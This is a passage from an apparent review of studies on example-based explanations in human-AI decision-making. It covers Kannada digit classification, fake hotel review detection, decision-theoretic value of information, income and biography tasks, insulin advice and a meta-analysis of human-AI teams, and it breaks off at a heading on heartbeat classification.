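People's own ratings don't show whether the examples helped them. They rated the examples' helpfulness at 3.71 out of 5 when the model misclassified Kannada digits and 3.49 when it misclassified familiar ones, although they missed far more of the Kannada errors. With both scripts, they rated examples most helpful when the classification was right. Ford and Keane suggest that people may call an explanation helpful just because the case was easy.

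### Typical digits instead of the closest ones

For their next experiment, Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, chose examples that were typical of the predicted class, even if they looked less like the new digit. Their method has six steps:

1. Find the patches that matter in single images. A program takes 1,000 training images of each digit, makes 500 altered versions of each with some patches hidden, and records how the network's output changes. (This is LIME, a common way of making heat maps.)
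2. Combine the results for each digit, and keep the patches that turn up often or in much the same place.
3. Check these patches across the whole class. The program blanks out each one in many images and measures how much the network's confidence changes. It discards those with little effect.
4. Sort the remaining patches into seven groups by shape, keep the most important one from each group, and remove near-duplicates.
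5. Build a prototype of each digit by taking, for every pixel, the median value across all the training images of that digit.
6. When the network classifies a new image, score the training images of the predicted digit by how far they differ from the prototype inside the chosen patches. Show the three with the lowest scores.

The score in the last step is

score = ρ × Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖².

N is the training image and P is the prototype, so N − P is the difference between them at every pixel. Mᵢ is a mask with a 1 for each pixel inside patch i and a 0 everywhere else, so multiplying by it (⊙) removes the differences outside the patch. The program squares the remaining differences and adds them up for each patch. The constant ρ, which Ford and Keane set to 1, can't change the ranking.

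This formula doesn't include the new image. If the program scores every training image of the predicted digit, as step 6 describes, every image that the network classifies as *nālku*, the Kannada 4, gets the same three examples. Ford and Keane also describe the method as re-ranking images near the new one, which would let the examples vary. Either way, the examples are more like prototypes than nearest neighbours.

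Ford and Keane randomly assigned 98 people to see either these typical examples or the twin system's neighbours. Each person saw samples of the Kannada digits, then judged 36 classifications, half of them wrong.

| | Twin system's neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of right classifications | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Average rating of wrong classifications | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Correct judgements | 65% | 70% |
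| Incorrect judgements | 21% | 17% |
| Time per classification | 15.68 seconds | 12.93 seconds |

People with typical examples were about 18% faster, and their accuracy was five percentage points higher. A rough calculation from the averages and the spread of scores, assuming groups of equal size, gives p ≈ 0.03 for the difference in accuracy. The table doesn't separate accuracy on right and wrong classifications, but the ratings of right ones were almost identical, so nearly all of the gain probably came from the wrong ones. Half of the classifications were wrong, so a five-point gain overall would mean catching about ten percentage points more of the errors.

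Examples less like the new digit can help because, when a label is wrong, the closest members of the predicted class are the least likely to reveal the error, as happened with the malamutes. These close members are often unusual ones that look like something else. In an invented case with a single measurement, the predicted class has a typical member at 0 and an unusual one at 3.

| New digit | Position | Distance to nearest neighbour | Distance to typical member |
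|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, ordinary handwriting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right label, unusual handwriting | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Wrong label | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The nearest neighbour looks equally close in all three cases, so the judge can't use closeness to spot the error. The typical member looks clearly different from the digit with the wrong label. However, the middle row shows that a correctly labelled digit in unusual handwriting also looks suspicious. Ratings for right classifications were almost identical, which suggests that this problem was small in the experiment, perhaps because Kannada-MNIST consists of clean, centred images. It could be larger for photographs of animals in odd poses.

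Ford and Keane also measured the distances on 50 right and 50 wrong classifications. The typical examples were farther from the new digit than the neighbours were (6.87 against 4.92) and closer to the prototype (4.14 against 5.55). The second result is expected, because the method selects images that are close to the prototype. It would be more informative to know whether the distance to the new digit grows more for wrong classifications than for right ones, but they give only the combined figures.

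The speed might have a simpler cause. If the same three examples appeared whenever the network predicted *nālku*, people would soon have recognised them and had less to examine. They would also have had several chances to learn what a *nālku* looks like, which could explain some of the extra accuracy.

This experiment also had no group without examples, so although typical examples beat nearest neighbours, they may only have done less harm. We also don't know whether the first four steps helped enough to justify the effort. Showing the prototype itself, or three random images of the predicted digit, would take much less work and would also avoid picking the most misleading members of the class.

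The participants didn't seem to notice the improvement. They rated the typical examples as no more helpful than the neighbours, and their trust in the system and satisfaction with it didn't differ significantly.

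## Fake hotel reviews: how much information two similar reviews add

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested how well people could spot fake hotel reviews. Unlike the later digit experiments, their study included a group that judged without examples. People who saw a model's prediction and two similar reviews were about eight percentage points more accurate than people who saw only the prediction. But people did almost as well when the researchers highlighted random words instead of showing similar reviews.

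Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) later used the experiment as a test case in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, which compares how much an explanation helps people with how much it could help an ideal decision-maker.

### One genuine review and one fake one

The data were 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and the other half were written for pay by online workers who imagined a stay. The model was a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word in a review. It was trained on 80% of the reviews and correctly classified 87% of the remaining 320.

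Lai and Tan recruited 80 people for each version of the task. After three practice reviews, each person judged 20 more and earned two cents extra for every right answer. Some saw only the review, and others also saw one or more of the following:

- Similar reviews: the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one from the training data, each labelled as genuine or fake.
- Highlights: the ten words with the largest weights, all in one colour.
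- Heat map: the same ten words, with darker shades for larger weights. The colours didn't show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake".
- Random highlights: the same number of words, chosen at random.
- Prediction: the model's answer, with or without a statement that the model was about 87% accurate.

| Shown with the review | Accuracy without the prediction | Accuracy with the prediction |
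|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 51.1% | 61.9% |
| Two similar reviews | 54.4% | 69.7% |
| Highlights | 55.9% | not tested |
| Heat map | 57.6% | 72.5% |
| Random highlights | not tested | 69.3% |
| Statement of 87% accuracy | not tested | 74.6% |

On their own, people did barely better than chance. The two similar reviews raised accuracy by 3.3 points (p = 0.056, just short of significance) when people didn't see the model's prediction, and by 7.8 points (p < 0.001) when they did. Every group still did much worse than the model alone. Loconte (2025) found much the same in a study of lie detection, where people working with a model's predictions either did worse than the model or made no difference.

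Everyone in the examples group saw one genuine review and one fake one, so the labels alone gave no clue to the answer. People had to decide which of the two was more like the new review, and this is hard to do well. In one screen from the experiment, the new review complains of a mildewy smell and runny eggs. The similar fake review complains about a small, worn room, while the similar genuine one is a long, cheerful account of a stay at the Hard Rock Hotel. A reader would naturally match the two complaints, but the fact that both reviews complain may have nothing to do with whether the writer stayed at the hotel.

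Reading two more reviews also took time. People who saw the similar reviews without the prediction averaged 14.4 minutes on the task, the longest of any group. Those who saw the prediction and the model's accuracy averaged 8.3 minutes.

### What an ideal agent could gain

In the framework of Guo, Ustun and Hullman, a task has a state that the judge doesn't know (whether the review is genuine or fake), a set of possible actions (calling it genuine or fake), and a score for each combination of state and action. The information the judge sees is called the signal. The ideal agent knows how often each signal occurs with each state and always takes the action with the highest expected score. It still makes mistakes, because a signal rarely shows for certain whether the review is genuine.

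Let R(V) be the ideal agent's average score when it sees the signal V:

R(V) = average over V of [the highest expected score of any action, given V].

R(∅) is its score with no signal, when it can only choose the action that is best on average. The value of information in V is R(V) − R(∅). Researchers can then separate three things that are easy to confuse:

- The information in the explanation alone is R(Z) − R(∅), where Z is the explanation.
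- The part that people lack is R(H, V) − R(H), where H is the answer people give without V. It is what the ideal agent gains from V when it already knows the person's answer.
- The measured effect is people's average score with the explanation minus their average score without it. It comes from an experiment and can be negative.

Suppose that 50 of 100 reviews are genuine and 50 are fake, and that each right answer scores one point. With no signal, the ideal agent scores 50. Suppose it then sees only whether each new review is closer to the similar genuine review or the similar fake one. The fake one is closer for 35 of the 50 fake reviews and 15 of the 50 genuine ones. The agent gives each new review the label of the closer one and scores 35 + 35 = 70, so the explanation alone adds 20 points.

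A person reading without help correctly labels 30 of the fake reviews and 30 of the genuine ones, 60 in total. To find what information this person lacks, we show the ideal agent both the person's answer and the closer review. In the table, we assume that the two are wrong independently of each other.

| Person's answer | Closer review | Fake reviews | Genuine reviews | Best answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
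| Fake | Fake | 21 | 6 | Fake | 21 |
| Fake | Genuine | 9 | 14 | Genuine | 14 |
| Genuine | Fake | 14 | 9 | Fake | 14 |
| Genuine | Genuine | 6 | 21 | Genuine | 21 |

The agent scores 70, so the person lacks 10 points' worth of information. If people score 63 when they see the similar reviews, the measured effect is 3 of a possible 10 points. Someone who already judged reviews by the same resemblance would score 70 alone, so the explanation would give them no new information, although it would still be worth 20 points by itself.

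If we add a prediction that is right 87% of the time, with errors unrelated to the other two signals, the odds that it is right are 87 to 13, or about 6.7 to 1. The strongest evidence against it comes when the person and the closer review both disagree with it, but the odds from that evidence are only 21 to 6, or 3.5 to 1. The ideal agent therefore accepts every prediction and scores 87. The similar reviews are informative in this example, but they don't help check this model. To help, they would have to give strong evidence in the cases where the model is wrong.

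An explanation can overlap a lot with what people already know. In a house-price example from Guo, Ustun and Hullman, knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material reduces the ideal agent's average error by 24.2 percentage points. If the agent already has a person's estimate of the price, those facts reduce the error by only 9 points.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, designed explanations around the information that people's own judgements lack. They combined SHAP, a common method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input, with a second display showing which inputs account for the value the prediction adds to people's own judgement. In their experiment, people improved more over their unaided decisions with both displays than with SHAP alone. Designers could likewise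 choose similar examples that supply information people tend to miss.

This approach assumes that any information people use will show up in their answers. That is questionable when the answer is only "genuine" or "fake", because someone who is 95% sure and someone who is 55% sure give the same answer. The calculation would then count some of what people know as information they lack.

### Why the ideal agent doesn't need the explanation

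The ideal agent in the example saw only a few signals. If it can read the whole review and see the prediction, the explanation can't improve its score at all. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* mentions this briefly, and Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove it with a theorem on comparing signals by the statistician David Blackwell. The argument is short:

1. The model, the training data and the rule for choosing examples are fixed. The review and the prediction therefore determine which two similar reviews appear.
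2. Take the best possible strategy for an agent that sees the review, the prediction and the similar reviews.
3. An agent that sees only the review and the prediction can work out which similar reviews would appear, and then do whatever that strategy requires. It takes the same action in every case, so it gets the same score.
4. The best score without the explanation is therefore at least as high as the best score with it. It can't be higher, because an agent that has the explanation can always ignore it.

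In symbols, R(X, Y, Z) = R(X, Y), where X is the review, Y is the prediction and Z is the explanation. The model computes the prediction from the review, so the same argument shows that R(X, Y) = R(X). Random highlights can't be computed from the review, but they don't change R either. Whether the review is genuine or fake doesn't affect which words are highlighted, so the agent could pick random words itself.

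Two labelled reviews contain facts that aren't in the new review, such as what another guest wrote about the Hard Rock Hotel. They still teach the ideal agent nothing about how the wording of reviews relates to whether they are fake, because it already knows this exactly. Assuming that the agent has this knowledge matters more for examples than for heat maps, because examples mainly help a person learn how cases and labels go together.

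The proof also requires that the explanation use only information about the case that the agent can also see. If a website retrieved other reviews from the same account, they could show that the writer had praised twelve hotels in one night. Even an ideal agent could use this new evidence.

Hullman concludes in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that researchers can estimate the highest possible score before recruiting participants, because it depends on the task and not on the explanation method. If the ideal agent does little better with the details of each case than without them, no explanation of this sort will help much, and the task is a poor test of explanations.

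### Why a real judge might need it

Real judges don't know which wording suggests that a review is fake. The word "Chicago", for example, is strongly associated with fake reviews, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places. Every participant could see the word, but few would have known that it was a sign of a fake review.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two kinds of judge that an explanation could help. One has inaccurate beliefs about how the inputs relate to the state being predicted, and may find it easier to learn from the explanation than from the inputs. The other has the right beliefs but doesn't act on them consistently, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation can help this judge check whether the prediction fits what they know.

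They argue that an explanation helps a judge who knows nothing about the subject only if it gives direct information about the state, such as how likely the prediction is to be right. The participants in the hotel experiment were close to this position, with an accuracy of 51.1%. They could learn something from the labels on the similar reviews about how wording relates to fakery, but only slowly, because they saw one pair at a time.

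Teaching people beforehand works a little better. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) gave people tutorials before the same task. In some tutorials, people guessed whether each of ten training reviews was fake, then saw the right answer and the model's prediction with the important words highlighted. Other people read a list of rules, for example that fake reviews tend to mention things outside the hotel, like husbands and business trips. Afterwards, people were right about 60% of the time with no further help.

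That is clearly above chance, but the models in the study scored 86.3% and 90.9%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the tutorials, even though one used ten examples chosen at random. People do seem to learn from labelled examples here, but there is no evidence that they learned more from carefully chosen examples than from random ones, or that examples worked better than written rules.

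### What the random highlights reveal

Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed the 2018 data to estimate how much adding each explanation to the prediction changed the average score. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Similar reviews raised the average by 0.08 (interval 0.04 to 0.11), heat maps by 0.10 and random highlights by 0.07.

Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, so the 0.07 can't have come from anything people learned from them. We need to separate right predictions from wrong ones, as Lai and Tan did, to see where it came from.

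| Shown with the prediction | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 65.1% | 60.0% |
| Random highlights | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| Two similar reviews | 75.5% | 69.8% |
| Heat map | 79.4% | 74.1% |
| Statement of 87% accuracy | 81.1% | 69.8% |

With the two similar reviews, people accepted 10.4 percentage points more of the model's right predictions and 9.8 points more of its wrong ones. They agreed with the model more often but were hardly any better at telling when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose because the model was right 87% of the time. If half of its predictions had been wrong, the same behaviour would have raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. With the heat map, the gain would have been 0.1 points.

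People therefore relied more on the model when something accompanied its prediction, no matter what it was. Another part of the experiment supports this. The researchers told some participants, falsely, that the model was about 50% accurate, which would make it useless for this task. Those participants were right 70.1% of the time, slightly more often than the people who saw similar reviews. When the researchers added that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times", participants' accuracy dropped to 65.1%, which was not significantly different from that of people who saw only the prediction.

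People followed the model more often with the real heat map than with random highlights (78.7% against 73.4%, p < 0.001). Lai and Tan took this as some evidence that people had learned from the heat map, but following the model more often isn't evidence of learning. Compared with random highlights, the heat map raised acceptance of wrong predictions by 8.2 points and of right ones by only 4.9. Highlights on words that seem relevant may be more persuasive than highlights on words like "the".

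Only about 210 of each group's roughly 1,600 answers concerned wrong predictions, so each percentage in the last column could easily be off by six points. Lai and Tan found that people accepted right predictions significantly more often than wrong ones in only two of the five groups, the one that knew the model's accuracy and the one that saw random highlights. The second result doesn't show that random highlights help people find errors, and a difference of a few points in favour of any other explanation deserves the same caution.

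Random highlights are also a better control for heat maps than for similar reviews. They show the effect of adding meaningless highlights to the screen, but two extra reviews give people much more to read. The right control for similar reviews would be one genuine review and one fake one, both chosen at random. Without it, we can't tell whether the similarity of the two reviews mattered.

Agreeing with the model more often was still the right thing to do in this experiment, because participants were close to guessing and the model was much more accurate. Guessing scores 50%, and the ideal agent scores at least 87% because it could accept every prediction. People who saw only the prediction closed at most 32% of that gap, and people who also saw the similar reviews closed at most 53%. Telling participants to accept every prediction would have closed more of the gap than showing them similar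 reviews did.

### Examples and heat maps for chest X-rays

An explanation can also contain information that people fail to use. Guo, Ustun and Hullman illustrate the difference with chest X-rays. They trained a model to predict from an X-ray whether a patient's heart was working poorly, according to blood tests, and produced heat maps with two standard methods. They also retrieved two similar X-rays for each patient, one for which the model gave the same answer and one for which it gave the other.

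The examples carried more information about the patient's condition than the heat maps. One likely reason is that a similar X-ray places the patient in a group, and the rate of heart trouble differs between groups. A heat map shows which part of the image influenced the model, but that part could be the heart whether or not the heart is healthy.

However, this is the information available to an ideal agent that knows the rate of heart trouble in each group. A doctor who sees one similar X-ray doesn't know that rate. No doctors used the explanations in this illustration, and the researchers inferred doctors' decisions from existing written reports on the X-rays. People did use the explanations with the hotel reviews, and the measured effect was slightly larger for heat maps than for examples.

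The result of such a comparison can also depend on how the task is scored. In the X-ray task, the agent decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not, while not ordering one scores a fixed amount between 0 and 1. If that amount is 0.2, the ideal agent orders a biopsy whenever the probability of the condition is above 20%. Doctors may disagree about the right threshold, so the researchers propose repeating the calculation for every possible one. A signal that does at least as well as another at every threshold is at least as good for any decision that depends on the same yes-or-no state.

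### The trouble with estimating these values

Calculating R(V) requires knowing how often each state occurs with each signal. That is easy when the signal has only two values, but no two hotel reviews are the same. If every review appears once in the data, an agent that has memorised the data knows the right answer to each one, so its estimated score is 100%.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman deal with this by coarsening the signals, which means sorting similar ones into groups and treating each group as a single signal. They split the data in half, use one half to estimate the share of fake reviews in each group, and check the estimates on the other half. They try many different numbers of groups and keep the version with the highest overall score, as long as the scores on the two halves differ by less than 0.01.

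The results therefore depend on the grouping. Using too few groups loses most of the information in a review, while using too many leaves little data for each group. If the 320 reviews that people judged were sorted into 50 groups, each estimate would be based on about three reviews. Grouping may also lose more information from some kinds of explanation than from others, which could affect the comparison between similar X-rays and heat maps.

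Coarsening also weakens the guarantee that nobody can beat the ideal agent. The agent sees only which group a review belongs to, so a person who reads the whole text might notice something the grouping has erased. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend showing people the coarsened signals in any experiment that uses the method, but the participants in 2018 had read full reviews.

The hotel data also don't record which similar reviews each participant saw, so the researchers had to generate new ones. They measured similarity by the words two reviews share, with more weight on rarer words. Any estimate of how much information the examples carried is therefore based on these replacements, not on the original examples that produced the measured effect of 0.08.

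Guo and colleagues avoid the grouping by training a program to predict the state from the signal and the person's answer. They then use its probabilities as the ideal agent's beliefs. But the estimate of how much information there is will be too low if the program is weak, and too high if it fits the data too closely. They recommend checking the program on data it hasn't seen, and they compare three kinds of program to see how much the results depend on which one is used.

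## Income, biographies and insulin doses: when people can use their own judgement

The people who judged hotel reviews had almost no knowledge to check the model's predictions against, but most people know at least a little about jobs and pay. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied how people combine such knowledge with an AI's predictions. People who saw two similar cases did better than either they or the AI did alone, while people who saw which features counted most did not.

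Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, got a less encouraging result with advice about insulin doses. Examples made people follow the advice more often, but didn't significantly improve their decisions. The two studies differ in many ways, but the most important difference may be that the similar cases in the 2023 study often showed the AI making mistakes, while the insulin examples showed only cases it got right.

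### Two tasks and two kinds of explanation

Chen and colleagues chose 26 participants from 237 volunteers. Most had graduate degrees, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning. Thirteen read profiles from American census data, listing details such as age, occupation and weekly working hours, and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000. The other thirteen read online biographies and guessed whether each person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. The AI was a random forest in both tasks.

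Participants practised on five cases with feedback, then judged 16 cases alone. Afterwards they judged the same 16 again with the AI's prediction, thinking aloud as they did so. Eight of the cases came with each kind of explanation:

- Feature-based: LIME estimated how much each attribute or word counted for or against the prediction. People saw a bar chart for incomes and coloured words for biographies.
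- Example-based: people saw the two nearest neighbours in the training data, each with its true label and the AI's prediction for it.

The researchers measured distance on the raw attributes or word counts, so the choice of neighbours didn't depend on the model. People could still learn something about the model from its predictions for those neighbours.

The AI was right on ten of each person's 16 cases, or 62.5%. The table shows how often people gave the right answer, calculated from the paper's counts.

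| Task | What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | No AI | 73% | 41% | 61% |
| Income | Prediction and features | 86% | 18% | 61% |
| Income | Prediction and examples | 91% | 38% | 71% |
| Biographies | No AI | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| Biographies | Prediction and features | 89% | 23% | 64% |
| Biographies | Prediction and examples | 85% | 49% | 71% |

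With both kinds of explanation, people did better than before when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer in 34 of 78 cases across the two tasks with examples, but in only 16 of 78 with features. Their accuracy with examples was 71%, which is complementary performance because it beat both the AI's 62.5% and their own 60% or 61%.

The study was small, and Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. The gain from examples over no AI had a p-value of 0.07 for incomes and 0.04 for biographies. Nobody saw the prediction without an explanation, so that gain includes any effect of the prediction itself. In Lai and Tan's hotel experiment, the prediction alone added nearly 11 points. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes how to avoid this problem by revealing the prediction and the explanation at separate stages of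 the same decision. The comparison between examples and features is more reliable, because people saw the prediction with both.

### Complementary performance at the AI's real accuracy

The researchers had deliberately included many of the AI's errors in the study. On a full set of test cases, the AI was right 80.8% of the time for incomes and 75.4% for biographies. If the AI were right that often and people behaved as they did in the study, their accuracy would be as follows.

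| | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| People alone | 66.9% | 62.7% |
| People with prediction and features | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| People with prediction and examples | 80.7% | 75.8% |

People with examples would no longer do better than the AI, only about as well as someone who accepted every prediction. They would still catch some of the AI's errors, but they would also reject some correct answers. Examples would still be clearly better than features for incomes, and slightly better for biographies.

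The original result still stands. It could apply if, for example, a system sends people only its doubtful cases, where the AI might well be right about 62.5% of the time. But for ordinary use of these two models, the study gives little reason to expect the combination to beat the AI alone.

### Three ways to overrule the AI

Chen and colleagues used the recordings to identify three kinds of intuition that led people to reject a prediction. They use "intuition" to mean any belief or rule of thumb that someone brings to the decision.

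- Intuition about the outcome: someone has a strong view of the answer and sticks to it. One participant ignored a prediction about a truck driver because they believed that hauling private goods pays well.
- Intuition about features: someone uses what they know about the attributes to find fault with the explanation. One participant rejected "teacher" because the biography mentioned the same sort of art venues as its two neighbours, who were both professors.
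- Intuition about the AI's limits: someone sees a sign that the prediction is unreliable, most often that the AI was wrong about the neighbours too.

Chen and colleagues argue that examples support all three. People can form their own view before looking at the neighbours, while coloured words distract them from the text. Neighbours can also teach people about features they hadn't considered. One participant noticed that a biography and its neighbour mentioned the same organisation, worked out that it had to do with teaching, and changed their answer from psychologist to teacher.

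The counts support the part about the AI's limits much better than the rest. The AI had misclassified both neighbours in 23 of the 78 cases it got wrong, and in none of the 130 it got right. The table separates those 23 errors from the others and shows how many cases in each group people got right before and after seeing the AI's prediction.

| The AI's errors | Cases | Right without the AI | Right with the AI |
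|---|---|---|---|
| With features | 78 | 31 (40%) | 16 (21%) |
| With examples, both neighbours misclassified | 23 | 15 (65%) | 20 (87%) |
| With examples, at most one misclassified | 55 | 23 (42%) | 14 (25%) |

Examples helped people reject the AI's wrong predictions when it had also got both neighbours wrong. On its other errors, people did almost as badly with examples as with features. So nearly all the protection came from seeing the AI's mistakes on similar cases, and there is little sign that similar cases help people resist a wrong prediction without that warning.

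The same goes for the claim that examples disturb people's own views less. When the AI was wrong and people had been right on their own, they gave up the right answer in 18 of 31 cases (58%) with features and 14 of 38 (37%) with examples. But without the cases that had two misclassified neighbours, the figure for examples rises to 12 of 23 (52%), not far from the figure for features.

The neighbours' labels also affected how readily people accepted a correct prediction. In 18 of the income cases shown with examples, the person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. People switched to the AI's answer in all 12 cases where it had classified both neighbours correctly, and in none of the six where it had misclassified one. They seem to have treated the neighbours as a small test of the AI's accuracy on similar cases.

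A computer could run that test without a person. In the income task, someone who accepted every prediction except those with two misclassified neighbours would have scored 75%, while people scored 71%. This rule comes from looking at the results, so it would need a trial on new cases. It might also reject some correct predictions, though it would have rejected none here.

The evidence for the other two kinds of intuition comes mainly from what people said. Their comments are good evidence that they reasoned in these ways, but not of how often the reasoning changed a decision. People who had been right on their own resisted the AI's errors more often than people who had been wrong, which is what we would expect if a strong view of the outcome helps. But they were judging the same cases for the second time, and may have found some of them easier.

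Chen and colleagues also suggest that examples especially help people who know little about the subject. The five participants with the lowest scores averaged 43.8% alone and 52.5% with examples. However, people picked for a low score usually do better the next time, partly because they were unlucky the first time. These five participants would also have scored 62.5% by accepting every prediction.

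Participants' preferences did not predict what helped them. Eleven preferred features, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred features had done better with examples.

### Advice about insulin

People with type 1 diabetes have to decide how much insulin to take before a meal. In the experiments by van der Waa and colleagues, Dutch volunteers without diabetes imagined making this decision. They read about a situation described by three factors, such as temperature, planned exercise and hours of sleep, and decided whether to take more or less insulin than usual. An invented system gave them advice.

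One group saw only the advice. Another also saw a rule, for example that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal one above 30. The third group saw a past situation that resembled the present one, where the same advice had proved correct, and another where different advice had proved correct. The researchers wrote these explanations by hand.

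One experiment tested whether 45 people understood the system, which was always right. After 18 situations, people who had seen rules were better at identifying which factor had decided the advice. People who had seen examples were no better at this than people who had seen no explanation. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved people's predictions of the system's advice in new situations.

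Another 45 people took part in the experiment on decisions. They first judged 18 situations and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then judged 30 more without feedback. The system's advice was right two-thirds of the time.

People followed the advice more often with rules (p = 0.049) and with examples (p < 0.001) than with no explanation. Their accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.19), although it was highest with examples. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that both kinds of explanation persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong.

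That is probably right, but their measure of persuasion counts right and wrong advice together, so it would also have risen if an explanation had made people accept more of the right advice but no more of the wrong advice. Accuracy would then have risen by as much as the share of advice that people followed. If people had become more willing to accept any advice, right or wrong, accuracy would have risen by only a third as much, which fits the results better. But with only 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest real improvement.

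### Why the results differ

The two studies differ in almost every part of the design.

| | Income and biographies | Insulin doses |
|---|---|---|
| What people knew | Everyday knowledge, plus five practice cases | What they learned from 18 cases with feedback |
| The AI | A model trained on real data | An invented set of rules |
| Share of predictions that were right | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Where the errors came from | Extra cases that the model had got wrong | Slightly wrong thresholds in the rules |
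| What the examples showed | The AI's successes and mistakes | Only correct advice |
| Did people first answer alone? | Yes | No |
| Did people think aloud? | Yes | No |
| Comparison | No AI, or the AI with features | Advice with no explanation |

The results conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons, as the last row shows. Chen and colleagues compared people who had both advice and examples with people who had no advice. Van der Waa and colleagues tested whether examples add anything to the advice, which is a harder test. Examples might have looked much better in the insulin experiment if one group had judged without the system.

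The kind of error probably matters more than the share of errors, which was nearly the same and so can't explain much. For example, the correct rules called for more insulin above 26 degrees, but the system applied this only above 31, so it ignored the heat at 28 degrees. Participants couldn't know from general knowledge where such a threshold lies and had to work it out from the feedback. General knowledge helps more when someone reads that a truck driver earns little.

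The examples couldn't help much with these errors either. If every example showed advice that had proved correct, none could come from between 26 and 31 degrees, where the system wrongly ignored the heat, so none could serve as a warning like the two misclassified neighbours. Chen and colleagues give the same explanation for an earlier study by Wang and Yin, which found no evidence that examples improved decisions more than features did. That study also showed only examples that the model had classified correctly.

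Answering first and thinking aloud may both have made people more willing to disagree with the AI. But the same people did both with features too and still accepted most of the AI's wrong predictions, so these steps weren't enough by themselves. They may still have been necessary for the examples to work, perhaps because someone in a hurry wouldn't notice that the AI had misclassified both neighbours.

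The studies can't separate these possibilities, because prior knowledge, the content of the examples and the procedure changed together. The content of the examples is the most likely explanation, given the counts from the income and biography tasks. An experiment could test this by giving people the same AI and the same cases, and varying only whether the examples can include the AI's mistakes.

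### What happens in other human-AI teams

Complementary performance is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments contributed several effect sizes because they had more than one condition.

People with an AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.64 (the difference between the two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (interval 0.07 to 0.39).

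When people were more accurate than the AI, people and AI together beat both by 0.46 on average. When the AI was more accurate, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that found both patterns using the same design.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
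| Photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The income and biography results fit this. On the chosen cases, people and the AI were about equally accurate, and together they did better than either did alone. If the AI performed at its normal accuracy, it would be much more accurate than people, and the advantage of working together would disappear.

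In the meta-analysis, the AI's explanations made no significant difference. But this comparison groups all kinds of explanation together, so the average can be close to zero if examples help people catch errors and highlighted features make them harder to catch, as in the 2023 study. The insulin experiments wouldn't have met the meta-analysis's inclusion criteria, because nobody made the decisions without the system's advice.

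### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, included the group that the 2023 study lacked. After eight practice applications, 288 people each decided whether to accept or reject eight loan applications. Some had no AI. The rest saw an AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%, either alone or with one of four explanations: three nearest neighbours, the contribution of each feature, a rule, or invented applications that would have received the opposite prediction. The AI was right on five of the eight applications.

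The improvement in accuracy that Cau and Spano highlight came from the invented applications, not from the neighbours. They based their neighbours on those in the 2023 study, but showed only the AI's prediction for each one. Without the true outcomes, people couldn't see whether the AI had been wrong about similar applicants. An AI also tends to make the same prediction for similar cases, so its predictions for the neighbours will often seem to confirm its answer even when that answer is wrong. Cau and Spano expected that people might just follow the majority of the neighbours' predictions.

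They also mention an earlier experiment they ran on stock trading. When the AI was confident but wrong, people followed it more often with example-based explanations than with feature-based or rule-based ones.

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) rebuilt the income and biography tasks, keeping the true labels but replacing the people with 14 language models told to act as participants. Each model judged 416 cases per task with no AI, with a prediction and features, and with a prediction and two neighbours. The models did so well on the biographies without help that they had little room to improve, and the researchers therefore relied mainly on the income task.

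They then ranked the three conditions by each model's accuracy and compared these rankings with the one for people, who were most accurate with examples, then with no AI, then with features. All 14 models' rankings correlated positively with the human ranking, but only four matched it exactly. Even an exact match is weaker evidence than it seems, because people scored 61.1% with no AI and 60.6% with features, a difference that could easily be chance. As Kenny and colleagues point out, comparing examples with no AI again mixes the effect of the prediction with that of the explanation.

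## Heartbeats and skin lesions: similar cases for physicians

Physicians know much more about their cases than the volunteers knew about birds or insulin doses, so similar cases might help them more. They can see whether a similar case resembles the patient in a way that matters. But they may have less to learn from the case's label, because they already know what common conditions look like. Most experiments with physicians are small, and several test a search for similar cases without showing the model's prediction.

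### Judging single heartbeats

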